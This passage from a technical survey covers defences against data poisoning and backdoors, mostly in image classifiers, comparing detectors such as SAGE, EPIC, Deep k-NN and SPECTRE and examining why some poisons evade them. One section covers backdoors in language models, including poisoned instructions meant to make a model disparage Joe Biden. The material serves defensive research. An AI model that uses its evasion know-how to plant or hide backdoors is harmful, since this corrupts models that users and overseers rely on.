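A poison can also lack close neighbours. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, look for such isolation in the gradients of the examples. They argue that an effective poison must imitate the gradient of the target with its false label, and so moves away from its own class during training. Poisons made from different base images take different paths, so they also end up far from one another. Their method, EPIC, trains the network for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then selects central examples in each class, called medoids. It assigns every other example to the medoid with the most similar gradient and drops any medoid that has no other example assigned to it. It repeats this every few epochs until training ends.

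In its developers' own tests, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. For bullseye polytope, with a fixed feature extractor and fine-tuning on all of CIFAR-10, success fell from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy. With the 500-image set that De Gaspari and colleagues used, EPIC still stopped every attack, but accuracy dropped from 89% to 74% at best.

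### SAGE: comparison with confirmed poisons

All the methods so far have to infer what a poison looks like. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, starts from a few examples that an expert has already confirmed as clean or poisoned, and compares every other training image with them. Each confirmed example $j$ has a value $g_j$ of 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. For a new image $i$, SAGE calculates

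$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the two representations. The result is a weighted share of poisons among the confirmed examples, with the most similar ones counting most. SAGE removes the image if this share is at least one half. The number τ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity decreases.

By default, the confirmed set has 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two poisons. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 9%. Because the clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, an image must be more similar to the poisons to score one half. If it is equally similar to both poisons, and equally similar to all the clean images, its similarity to the poisons must be higher by at least $\ln(10)/\tau$. Han and colleagues report learned values of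 τ of about 13 in one comparison and about 3.5 in another, which require differences of 0.18 and 0.65.

A classifier trained on so few examples would memorise them. SAGE therefore takes its representations from a network trained on CIFAR-100 and does no training on the confirmed set. Han and colleagues train the network with the same formula that SAGE uses for detection. In each step, some images serve as references with known class labels, and the network predicts the labels of the others from their similarity to the references. This rewards the network for placing images of the same class close together. An ordinary classifier only has to make classes separable by flat boundaries, which doesn't guarantee that similar images lie close together. Training takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes.

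The clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues drew them at random from the whole dataset, SAGE wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 with a balanced set. It also needed about five confirmed poisons instead of two to find most of the other poisons.

### The 2026 comparison

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Deep k-NN, EPIC and Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons in each training set. Meta-Sift, by Zeng and colleagues, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part has a high loss on the other. Poisons should end up in the high-loss part, because they differ from clean data in their images, their labels or both.

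Meta-Sift was designed to pick out a small, reliably clean subset that other defences can use as a reference. The subset has to be very pure, because Zeng and colleagues found that one poison among 100 reference images reduced the share of poisons found by one such defence from 99.95% to 3.11%. Han and colleagues instead used Meta-Sift to remove the 1,000 images it ranked as least likely to be clean. A method that reliably finds 1,000 clean images may still fail to find all 500 poisons.

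Two of the attacks, feature collision and bullseye polytope, targeted a fixed, known feature extractor. The third, gradient matching, targeted a network trained from scratch. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8, 16 or 22 of its 255 levels. Each defence column gives the average number of poisons found, the total number of images removed and the attack success rate afterwards, over 20 trials.

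| Attack and pixel limit | Success, no defence | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC | Meta-Sift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, 8 | 15% | 490 / 995 / 0% | 34 / 221 / 0% | 388 / 9,192 / 0% | 37 / 1,000 / 15% |
| Collision, 16 | 25% | 497 / 769 / 0% | 85 / 273 / 10% | 454 / 9,190 / 0% | 42 / 1,000 / 25% |
| Collision, 22 | 35% | 496 / 831 / 0% | 115 / 303 / 10% | 374 / 9,196 / 0% | 30 / 1,000 / 35% |
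| Bullseye, 8 | 100% | 500 / 847 / 0% | 65 / 252 / 20% | 448 / 9,243 / 10% | 70 / 1,000 / 25% |
| Bullseye, 16 | 100% | 496 / 832 / 0% | 176 / 363 / 0% | 481 / 9,237 / 15% | 84 / 1,000 / 35% |
| Bullseye, 22 | 95% | 500 / 858 / 0% | 219 / 406 / 10% | 427 / 9,290 / 0% | 105 / 1,000 / 40% |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75% | 482 / 844 / 0–5% | 19 / 205 / 10% | 58 / 19,405 / 10% | 24 / 1,000 / 20% |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 95% | 480 / 897 / 5% | 39 / 225 / 10% | 60 / 20,174 / 5% | 51 / 1,000 / 40% |
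| Gradient matching, 22 | 100% | 496 / 827 / 0–5% | 56 / 242 / 5% | 57 / 20,002 / 5% | 59 / 1,000 / 60% |

SAGE found at least 96% of the poisons in every setting, and about half to two thirds of the images it removed were poisons. No other method came close on both measures. EPIC found most of the collision and bullseye poisons, but only by removing almost a fifth of the data.

Against gradient matching, EPIC removed about 40% of the images but fewer than 60 of the poisons. Removing as many images at random would have caught about 200, so most of the poisons must have looked less isolated than an average clean image. This is compatible with an earlier result from Yang and colleagues, who found that the smallest group of gradient-matching poisons able to sustain an attack contained only about 8% of them, or 40 of 500. They argue that the other poisons could not be altered enough to match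 the target, and that the gradients of these poisons formed larger groups within their own class.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE did less well. It found 126 of 250 bullseye poisons and wrongly removed 61 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% (six successful trials) to 10% (two). Deep k-NN found 78 poisons and lowered the success rate to 20%, while EPIC removed 40% of the dataset without lowering it. Han and colleagues suggest that this attack needs a large share of its poisons to work.

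They also tested four clean-label backdoors, *Narcissus* and three versions of Wicked Oddities, each of which poisoned 10% of one CIFAR-10 class. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Narcissus* | 91% | 13% | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Wicked, patch trigger | 90% | 27% | 89% | 90% | 7% |
| Wicked, blended trigger | 94% | 46% | 94% | 56% | 10% |
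| Wicked, wave trigger | 94% | 34% | 94% | 76% | 7% |

Activation clustering nearly stopped *Narcissus* but had almost no effect on the other three attacks. Its optimised trigger may make the *Narcissus* poisons cluster more tightly, while the images in the other attacks were chosen for their influence on training and may vary more.

FLARE had the lowest rates on the Wicked attacks, but accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. Its false positive rate depends heavily on one threshold, and the value used may not have suited these attacks.

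SAGE kept accuracy at 93–95% but left a substantial backdoor in every case. Its network places images of the same class together despite differences in detail, which could make it less sensitive to a small fixed trigger.

### The price of two confirmed poisons

SAGE needs confirmed poisoned examples from the same attack, which gives it information that the other methods lack. Han and colleagues expect these examples to come from forensic investigations, incident response or expert inspection. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a few confirmed poisons help than of how SAGE would perform in place of Deep k-NN on a dataset that nobody has investigated.

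Even two poisoned examples can be hard to find. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so an inspector who recognised every poison would have to check about 200 random images to find two. An inspector with the detection and false-alarm rates that Zeng and colleagues measured for professional annotators would have to check more than 1,400. That inspector would also wrongly flag about 130 clean images, and a further test would be needed to separate them from the two poisons. In the attack that poisoned 0.00025% of a captioned-image dataset, even a perfect inspector would have to check about 800,000 images.

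The search is easier if the defender knows which class to inspect, for example after discovering that the model classifies a particular airplane as a frog. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the poisons made up about 10% of their class, so a perfect inspector would need to check only about 20 frog images. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning up after a discovered attack than to screening new data.

A wrongly confirmed example could also do a lot of damage in such a small set. Han and colleagues did not test what happens if a poison is among the 20 clean examples. They point out that an attacker could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two of them no longer represent the rest. This might weaken the attack, but they leave measuring that trade-off to future work.

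### Why Deep k-NN found so few poisons in 2026

Deep k-NN found 799 of 800 collision poisons in 2019 but only 34 to 115 of 500 in 2026. The attacks succeeded in only 0–10% of the 2026 trials, even though the detector missed most of the poisons. A possible explanation for both results is that most of the 2026 poisons never came near the target in representation space. Their neighbours would then be mostly frogs, so the detector would miss them, and they would do little to change how the model classifies the target.

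The value of k does not explain the difference. Both tests used k = 5,000, which is more than enough for 500 poisons. But the attacks and the way of counting them differed in several respects:

| | 2019 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons per set | 50 | 500 |
| Limit on pixel changes | A penalty, with no fixed limit | 8, 16 or 22 of 255 levels |
| Copy of the target blended in | Yes | Little room within the limit |
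| Network | Small AlexNet variant | ResNet-18 |
| Attacks counted | Only those that worked undefended | All |
| Success without a defence | 100%, by selection | 15–35% |

When Schwarzschild and colleagues reconstructed the original collision attack, they blended in 30% of the target, which can change a pixel by up to 76 levels, more than three times the loosest limit in the 2026 test. The 2019 attack could therefore alter its poisons more to reach the target, and Peri and colleagues discarded the sets that failed. Their recall of 799 out of 800 covers only successful attacks, while the 2026 figures cover every poison the attacker made.

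The poisons that Deep k-NN missed can't have been deep among the 5,000 airplanes, at least in the representation it examined. Even if all 499 other poisons were nearby, most of the 5,000 nearest neighbours of a poison there would be airplanes, so the detector would have removed it. The number of poisons found also rose with the pixel limit, from 34 to 115 for collision and from 65 to 219 for bullseye, as expected if a looser limit lets more poisons move in among the airplanes. However, if the target is an unusual airplane close to the frogs, a missed poison could have collided with it and still had mostly frogs as neighbours.

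It is less certain whether the missed poisons were harmless. De Gaspari and colleagues have direct evidence that this was so for their own detector, because the poisons that overlapped with clean images of their own class had no effect on the model. They examined 200 poisons from each attack and found that many collision poisons failed in this way, but almost no gradient-matching poisons did. It is still only an inference that the poisons Deep k-NN missed in 2026 were harmless.

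The collision results give it some support. At the strictest pixel limit, Meta-Sift removed 37 poisons and Deep k-NN removed 34, but the attack still succeeded in three of 20 trials after Meta-Sift and in none after Deep k-NN. Over all three limits, 15 of 60 attacks succeeded without a defence, 15 after Meta-Sift and four after Deep k-NN. This suggests that Deep k-NN removed the poisons the attacks depended on, although the numbers are small. The low success rate after Deep k-NN is also partly due to the attack itself, which failed in 45 of the 60 trials without any defence.

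Bullseye polytope is a better test because it almost always worked without a defence. At the strictest limit, Deep k-NN missed about 435 of 500 poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. The missed poisons were therefore enough for the attack in four of the 20 trials. In the other 16, they may have been harmless or too few. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest group able to sustain a bullseye attack on a fixed extractor contained about 90% of the poisons. If the same was true here, removing any 65 of the 500 would usually stop the attack. Meta-Sift's result fits this explanation, because it removed about 70 poisons and left a similar success rate of 25%.

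For gradient matching, the filter may have had little to do with the fall in success. At the strictest limit, Deep k-NN removed only 205 images, 19 of them poisons, yet the success rate dropped from 75% to 10% and accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 0.4% of a dataset should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, so the defended networks may have been trained differently from the undefended ones, which could weaken an attack by itself. Yang and colleagues found that shortening training from 200 epochs to 40 lowered the success rate of undefended gradient matching from 45% to 25%, and accuracy from 95% to 92.5%. Adding Deep k-NN to the shorter training lowered the success rate only to 21%.

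The same concern applies to SAGE's success rates for gradient matching, where accuracy also fell by about five points after the removal of fewer than 900 images. The concern does not affect the number of poisons SAGE found.

Dey and Islam also found that detecting flipped labels better did not always protect the model better. On two of four pairs of classes, a rival method ranked the poisons better than their own comparison with class centres. Yet on one of those pairs, dogs classified as cats, the model retrained after the rival's filtering had 2.6 times the attack success rate of the model retrained after theirs. Researchers could test whether missed poisons are harmless by training one model on the clean data plus only those poisons, and comparing it with another trained on the clean data plus an equal number of poisons chosen at random from the full set.

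## Whether every effective poison separates from clean data

If the poisons that detectors miss are harmless, then every poison that works must stand out somewhere. Many detectors assume that it stands out in the representation. Researchers call this assumption latent separability: in a network trained on poisoned data, the poisoned and clean examples of a class form distinguishable groups. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

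1. An effective poison changes what the model computes.
2. The change appears in the representation as a signal that the poisons share.
3. At the layer the defender examines, this signal is large compared with the natural variation of the class.
4. The poisons therefore separate from the clean examples.

### Why a network might separate its poisons

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) offers two explanations for why poisoned data can separate from clean data. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to photographs of automobiles and labels them "cat". For the network to fit these labels, the trigger has to override every feature that makes the image look like an automobile, which takes a very strong signal. The network may also learn a separate shortcut from the trigger to "cat" that doesn't use the features it has learned for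 cats or automobiles. Nothing then pushes triggered automobiles and real cats towards similar representations.

The last layer shows how far the idea of overriding goes. For a representation $r$, it prefers "cat" to "automobile" when $(w_c - w_a)\cdot r + b > 0$, where $w_c$ and $w_a$ are the weights for the two classes and $b$ is a constant. Suppose that the left side equals $-m$ for a clean automobile, and that the trigger shifts the automobile's representation by $\delta$. The network then fits the false label only if

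$$(w_c - w_a)\cdot\delta > m$$

Every poisoned automobile therefore has to move at least a certain distance in the same direction, which supports the premise of a shared signal. But that direction is towards the cats, and the inequality would also hold if the poisons ended up in the middle of the cats, where no detector could separate the two. If the poisons usually end up beside the cats instead, that is a tendency of trained networks, not a requirement of the attack.

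A clean-label poison needs an even smaller shift, because it is usually on the correct side of the decision boundary before the attacker modifies it.

### Six standard attacks

Qi and colleagues tested how general the tendency is with six standard attacks on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisons each. The attacks were BadNets, TaCT, the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues, Blend, Dynamic and ISSBA. Blend overlays a faint second image, while Dynamic and ISSBA use triggers that differ from image to image. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time.

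The table shows the silhouette score of the target class and the share of poisons that each detector removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Silhouette | Tran and colleagues | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 88% | 31% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 64% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
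| TaCT | 0.29 | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 0.26 | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

The silhouette score here compares poisoned with clean images using their true labels, so a defender, who lacks those labels, could not compute it. Clean images dominate the average because they make up about 97% of the class. A score of 0.26 means roughly that a typical clean image was a third farther from the poisons than from other clean images, and a score of 0.47 means it was nearly twice as far.

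All six attacks therefore left some separation, and SPECTRE could use it every time. It removed only 0.2% of the clean images, and after retraining no attack succeeded more than 7.7% of the time. Dynamic and ISSBA use triggers that vary from image to image, so their results are good evidence that poisoned images share a signal in the network's representations.

The other detectors can fail even when the poisons do not overlap with clean images. Activation clustering removed nothing from the ISSBA data, clean or poisoned, although the silhouette score was 0.39. Its rule for deciding whether a class contains poison must have marked every class as clean. The averages near 33% and 67% suggest something similar, with a detector catching nearly all the poisons in one or two of the three runs and none in the others.

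The effect of missed poisons also varied greatly between attacks. Tran and colleagues' detector left about 55 poisons in each of the ISSBA and TaCT datasets. After retraining, the ISSBA attack succeeded 1.1% of the time and the TaCT attack 96.4%.

Attacks designed to evade these detectors have defeated all four. An analyst who already knew which images were poisoned could still find a small difference between them and the clean images. A poison can therefore be separable in principle even if nobody could separate it without already knowing which images are poisoned. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could remove the difference completely.

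### A backdoor confined to the last layer

An effective poison must change the model, but not necessarily its representation. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, the victim takes a network pretrained on ImageNet and trains only its last layer to distinguish two classes. The poisons are correctly labelled images of one class, which the attacker has altered so that their representations are closer to those of triggered images from the other. The trigger does not appear in the training data.

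Adding 100 poisons to 800 clean images lowered accuracy on triggered images to 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.2%. A conventional attack with a visible trigger and wrong labels lowered accuracy on triggered images only slightly further, to 42.4%.

The detector of Tran and colleagues found none of the 100 poisons for eight of the ten pairs of classes, 8 for another pair and 55 for the last. Each time, it flagged 135 of the 900 images in the class. About 15 poisons would be expected among 135 images chosen at random, so the detector did much worse than chance on the eight pairs. For those pairs, the poisons must have been near the middle along the direction in which the class varies most, with clean images at both ends.

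A two-dimensional plot in the paper shows little separation between hidden-trigger poisons and the clean images of their class, which makes sense given how the attack works. In a dirty-label backdoor, the poisoned image comes from another class, so training has to move its representation a long way. A hidden-trigger poison starts out in its own class, and the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255.

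Training does not increase the separation either, because it changes only the boundary in the last layer. A defender who examines the second-to-last layer sees the same representations as before the attack.

According to the covariance formula, a gap of about 3.2 times the largest natural standard deviation would have been enough at this poison fraction to turn the direction of greatest variance towards the poisons, so the gap was probably smaller for most pairs. A detector that first rescales the natural variation, as SPECTRE does, might still have detected the gap. The experiment is strong evidence against the premise that the signal is large, but it does not rule out a weaker one.

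Training more layers could amplify the difference, and would also weaken the attack. When the attacker prepared the poisons for an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three.

### Ten attacks in three spaces

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces of ten backdoor attacks on four image collections. They measured how much the trigger changes an image (input space) and how far poisoned or triggered images separate from clean ones in the representation (feature space). They also looked for a few channels, which are a network's internal filters, that are unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually influential (parameter space).

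The table gives the average trace size for six of the attacks, scaled from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest on the same dataset.

| Attack | Trigger | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Overlaid image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BppAttack | Fewer colour levels | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
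| *Narcissus* (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Tajalli and colleagues rate the traces of clean-label attacks as high in input space and low to mixed in feature space. The high rating comes mainly from Narcissus. Grond also requires control over the training process, which an attacker who only supplies data does not have. Across 76 trained models, the sizes of the traces in the two spaces were almost unrelated (average rank correlation −0.09). The visibility of a trigger is therefore a poor guide to whether the poisoned images form a distinct group in the representation.

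One *Narcissus* result contradicts the conclusion that effective poisons separate from clean data. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, or 3% of the target class, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time, but the silhouette score was −0.007, which means that by this measure the poisoned training images did not form a group.

A second feature-space measure, based on test images with the trigger, did show a large shift. It was 1.90 for *Narcissus*, compared with 2.08 for Blend and 2.54 for BadNets at the same poison fraction. The trigger therefore strongly affected the representation at test time. But the defender has only the training images, and the poisoned ones lay among the clean ones.

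This result came from a single trained model, and Tajalli and colleagues computed the silhouette score after compressing the representations with t-SNE, a plotting method that can distort distances. The result also depends on the amount of poison. The score for the same attack rose to 0.49 when half of the target class was poisoned. In tests by Han and colleagues, activation clustering nearly stopped *Narcissus* when a tenth of the class was poisoned. A larger poisoned group probably makes the network more likely to learn the pattern as a separate feature.

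Targeted poisons are another exception, because they share no trigger. The gradient-matching poisons of Geiping and colleagues were distributed like clean images even in a network that had trained on them from scratch.

### Other networks and failed attacks

Whether a poison separates also depends on the type of network. For each network, Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by the size of their traces in feature space. The rankings for two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, put about 24 of the 28 pairs of attacks in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.73). The rankings for ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares, matched on about 19 pairs (τ = 0.35).

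Part of this difference arose because some attacks failed on the transformer. WaNet's success rate fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1%, and BppAttack's from 99.8% to 3.5%. A failed attack leaves little to detect, and Tajalli and colleagues warn against mistaking this for stealth. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, BppAttack shifted the representation by 1.36 when 5% of the images were poisoned and by only 0.05 when 0.3% were, but its success rate also fell from 98.4% to 4.7%.

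Excluding the 15 of 76 models with success rates below 60% did not change which attack had the smallest trace in each space. The attack with the smallest trace in feature space was designed to avoid detectors of this kind. It still had the smallest trace there under a stricter threshold of 80%, but that result depended on a single model. No attack had the smallest trace in all three spaces, which gives defenders a reason to look beyond the representation.

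### Influence on the parameters

An effective attack has to change the trained parameters, even if it does not change the representations of the poisons. Influence functions estimate how much of this change is due to each training example. Removing example $i$ from a training set of $n$ shifts the parameters by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$ is the gradient of the example's loss and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Each example thus has a vector with one entry per parameter, and a defender can look for groups among these vectors in the same way as among representations.

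*Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how well poisoned data separates from clean data in influence space and in representation space, using eight backdoor attacks on three datasets. The silhouette score was on average 122% higher in influence space. Detection in influence space also lowered the average attack success rate to 3.8%, compared with 47.2% for detection in representation space.

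These vectors can cover every layer, so they may contain differences that are missing from the final representation. A backdoor confined to the last layer is harder to detect. For the usual classification loss, an example's gradient in the last layer is its representation multiplied by the model's prediction error. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ rescales the result, much as whitening does. If the model predicts a poison's label as confidently as it predicts the labels of clean images, the poison's influence through the last layer may reveal little more than its whitened representation would.

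The same formula also gives an estimated influence close to zero for any example the model fits well, because the prediction error on that example is close to zero. A poison that the model has learned perfectly can therefore look unimportant. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) corrects for this bias against low-loss examples and reports that the correction often improves influence estimates by a factor of ten or more.

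A defender can also measure how training examples influence one another. *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph* (2021) assumes that removing one poison affects the model's prediction on another poison more than removing a clean example affects its prediction on another clean one. It links all the training examples in a graph, weights each link by estimated influence, and searches for the group with the highest average weight. The poisons must still have something in common, but they need not be close together in the representation.

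Results on language models are less favourable. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) ranked training examples by their influence on an output obtained by activating the backdoor, so the defender must already have seen the attack work. The ranking was accurate when the data contained one trigger. With several triggers it was much less accurate, and simply comparing representations worked better. *f-INE* (2025) searched for instructions that an attacker had added to make a model speak negatively about Joe Biden. Its method placed just over 60% of them in the most influential fifth of the data, compared with 44% for an earlier method and the 20% expected from a random ranking.

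### Loss over the course of training

Poisons can also differ from clean examples in how the model learns them. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025), record each example's loss after every epoch. The level of the loss is not a reliable sign of poison. For an ordinary patch trigger, the poisons had a lower loss than clean images, but for *Narcissus* they had a higher one. For a trigger that works on only one source class, the two curves overlapped. The detector, Telltale, therefore examines the shape of each curve:

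1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual, and keep only the part of each loss curve after the network has converged. In one test this was epochs 93 to 120.
2. Compress each curve to a short vector with an encoder designed for sequences.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the vector as a sum of waves, and record the amplitude and phase of each wave.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions.

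DBSCAN does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as a single cluster. When Gao and colleagues used k-means with two clusters instead, it wrongly flagged 51% of the images in clean datasets.

These are some of the main results:

| Test | Training data poisoned | Poisons found | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
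| One source class, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 0.31% |
| *Narcissus*, CIFAR-10 | 0.05% | 96% | 0.61% |
| Spoken digits | 1% | 94.7% | 0.27% |
| Age estimation from faces | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 | None | – | 1.24% |

The *Narcissus* test had only 25 poisons, and Telltale found 24 of them. It also flagged about 300 clean images, so a flagged image had about a 7% chance of being poison. Losing 300 of 50,000 images matters little to a defender who wants to clean a dataset, but that many false positives is a high error rate for one who wants to identify a malicious contributor. ASSET, a detector that requires a reserve of clean data, found 91% of the same poisons but flagged 37% of the images in clean CIFAR-10.

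Age estimation has no classes, so detectors that sort representations by label cannot be used on it in the usual way. Telltale can still be applied because it relies on the loss, which every training task has.

It is less clear why the method works. Without the Fourier transform, Telltale found only 83.3% of the poisons in one test and flagged 40.1% of the clean images. Gao and colleagues conclude that the transform makes the poisons easier to separate. But a Fourier transform by itself keeps all distances between points in proportion. The improvement must come from recording amplitude and phase, or from the change in scale, which matters because DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which points are neighbours. If scale is the reason, a different radius might have worked almost as well without the transform.

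Telltale's misses give some support to the idea that undetected poisons tend to be harmless. It missed 67 poisons with a warping trigger and 14 with image-specific triggers. The trained model did not assign the attacker's label to 40 of the 67 or to 9 of the 14, so it had not learned these as the attacker intended. However, the model had learned the other 32 poisons that Telltale missed.

Gao and colleagues also tested Telltale on an attack designed to make poisons hard to separate from clean images by their representations. Telltale found 95.3% of the poisons and flagged 1.97% of the clean images, its highest false positive rate in these tests. This shows that poisons can be detected from their loss even when their representations hardly separate. But the attack did not try to disguise the loss. An attacker who knew about Telltale could try to give poisons the loss curves of clean images.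 The experiments did not include such an attack, or any targeted poisons without a trigger.

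## Whether a separate group is poison or a rare natural group

When a detector finds a distinct group within a class, the group may be poisoned or natural. Photographs of cats in hats, for example, might form a cluster because an attacker pasted the hats in or because some owners put hats on their cats. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can tell such cases apart without assumptions about the data or the attack.

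### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

SPECTRE assumes that clean representations follow a bell curve, but nobody has formally described the distribution of photographs in a way that would justify this. Khaddaj and colleagues give three examples of why this matters.

They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these images was more likely to classify other images as cats when a hat was added. The other two examples require no change to the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the photograph as a tennis ball, and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a model more likely to classify it as a deer.

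If an attacker and a group of cat owners could produce exactly the same dataset, a detector that sees only the dataset must give the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers will be wrong. No such detector can therefore be right about every possible dataset.

The examples only illustrate how close real data may come to this situation. The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so a detector might have found traces of the editing. Tennis balls and antlers are genuine signs of their classes, so they resemble a planted trigger less than a hat used to signal "cat" does.

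### A theorem about universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on poison detection in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector must decide whether a dataset of $N$ examples contains any poison, which is easier than finding the poisoned examples. It is given the exact distribution of clean data but not the attacker's distribution. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than chance. This holds even when the clean and poisoned distributions barely overlap.

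If the number of possible examples is finite but large, an error rate of α requires roughly

$$N \ge \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible examples and β is the permitted overlap between the two distributions. There are $256^{3072}$ possible images of CIFAR-10 size, so for an overlap of 1% the required $N$ is a number with about 3,700 digits.

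Suppose, for example, that clean images are random draws from all possible images, while the attacker draws from a secret 1% of them. Until some image appears twice, the poisoned dataset looks just like a clean one.

This case is very different from a real attack, because a network could not learn a useful trigger from an arbitrary secret subset. Because the theorem does not require the poison to affect the model, it rules out a universal detector but not one limited to poisons that work. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific settings.

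### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues identify four kinds of assumption in earlier defences, each of which an attacker can violate:

| Assumption | Defence that uses it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons separate from clean data in the representation | Activation clustering, SPECTRE | Attackers can design poisons that hardly separate |
| The trigger has a particular size or shape | Searches for small triggers | A hat can be large and look natural |
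| Training on poisons does not improve accuracy on clean data | Inverse self-paced learning | Clean-label poisons can improve it |
| The features a model needs each occur in more examples than the attacker can alter | Groups of models trained on separate parts of the data | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature φ is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a red square. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property:

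$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y)\in S : \phi(x)=1\}$$

A feature is strong if adding one more example of it to the training set greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They measure the output by the margin $f(z;S')$, where $S'$ is the subset of the data used for training. This is the model's score for the label that example $z$ carries, minus its highest score for any other label. The output function is the average margin when training includes exactly $k$ examples with the feature:

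$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z;S') \,\big|\, |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z\notin S'\big]$$

The average covers all examples $z$ in the support and random training subsets that leave $z$ out. The k-strength is the effect of adding one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose 750 training images are poisoned with a red square and the label "airplane". The average margin on these images might be −5 if training includes none of the other poisoned images and +5 if it includes all of them. Each poisoned image then adds about 0.013 to the margin on average. Adding one image with a weak feature, such as grass, would change the margin much less.

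An effective backdoor must have high strength at some value of $k$, because its output function has to rise from a low value to a high one. The formal assumption is that if there are $p$ poisons and each training subset contains a share α of the data, the trigger is the strongest feature at $k = \alpha p$ and exceeds every other feature with the same support size by at least δ.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

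The defender does not know which feature is the trigger, so the algorithm searches for a group of examples that strongly affect one another:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data and record each model's margin on every example.
2. For each example $z$, fit a datamodel. This is a list of weights $w_{zj}$, one for each training example $j$, whose sum over a subset predicts the margin on $z$ after training on that subset.
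3. Start with a random group of examples and swap members in and out as long as this raises the group's estimated strength.
4. Repeat this from 1,000 random starts for each of several group sizes. Score each example by how often it ends up in the final group, giving smaller groups more weight, and remove the highest-scoring examples.

For a group $G$ of $p$ examples among $n$, the estimated strength is

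$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in G}\Big[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j\in G} w_{zj} - \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j\notin G} w_{zj}\Big]$$

This compares how much members of the group raise one another's margins with how much outsiders do.

Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisons are exactly the group of size $p$ with the highest estimate if $\delta > 2pC\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n^{1/4}$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the datamodels' mean squared error, not the poison fraction, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The proof seems to work without the factor $p$, because strength is an average over the group. Even without it, the condition is demanding. With 50,000 images and a lead $\delta$ of 0.01, $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ would have to be below about 0.0003.

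The guarantee also requires the defender to know $p$ and find the best group. Finding the best group is computationally intractable in general, and the practical algorithm only approximates the search.

### Results for the strongest-feature method

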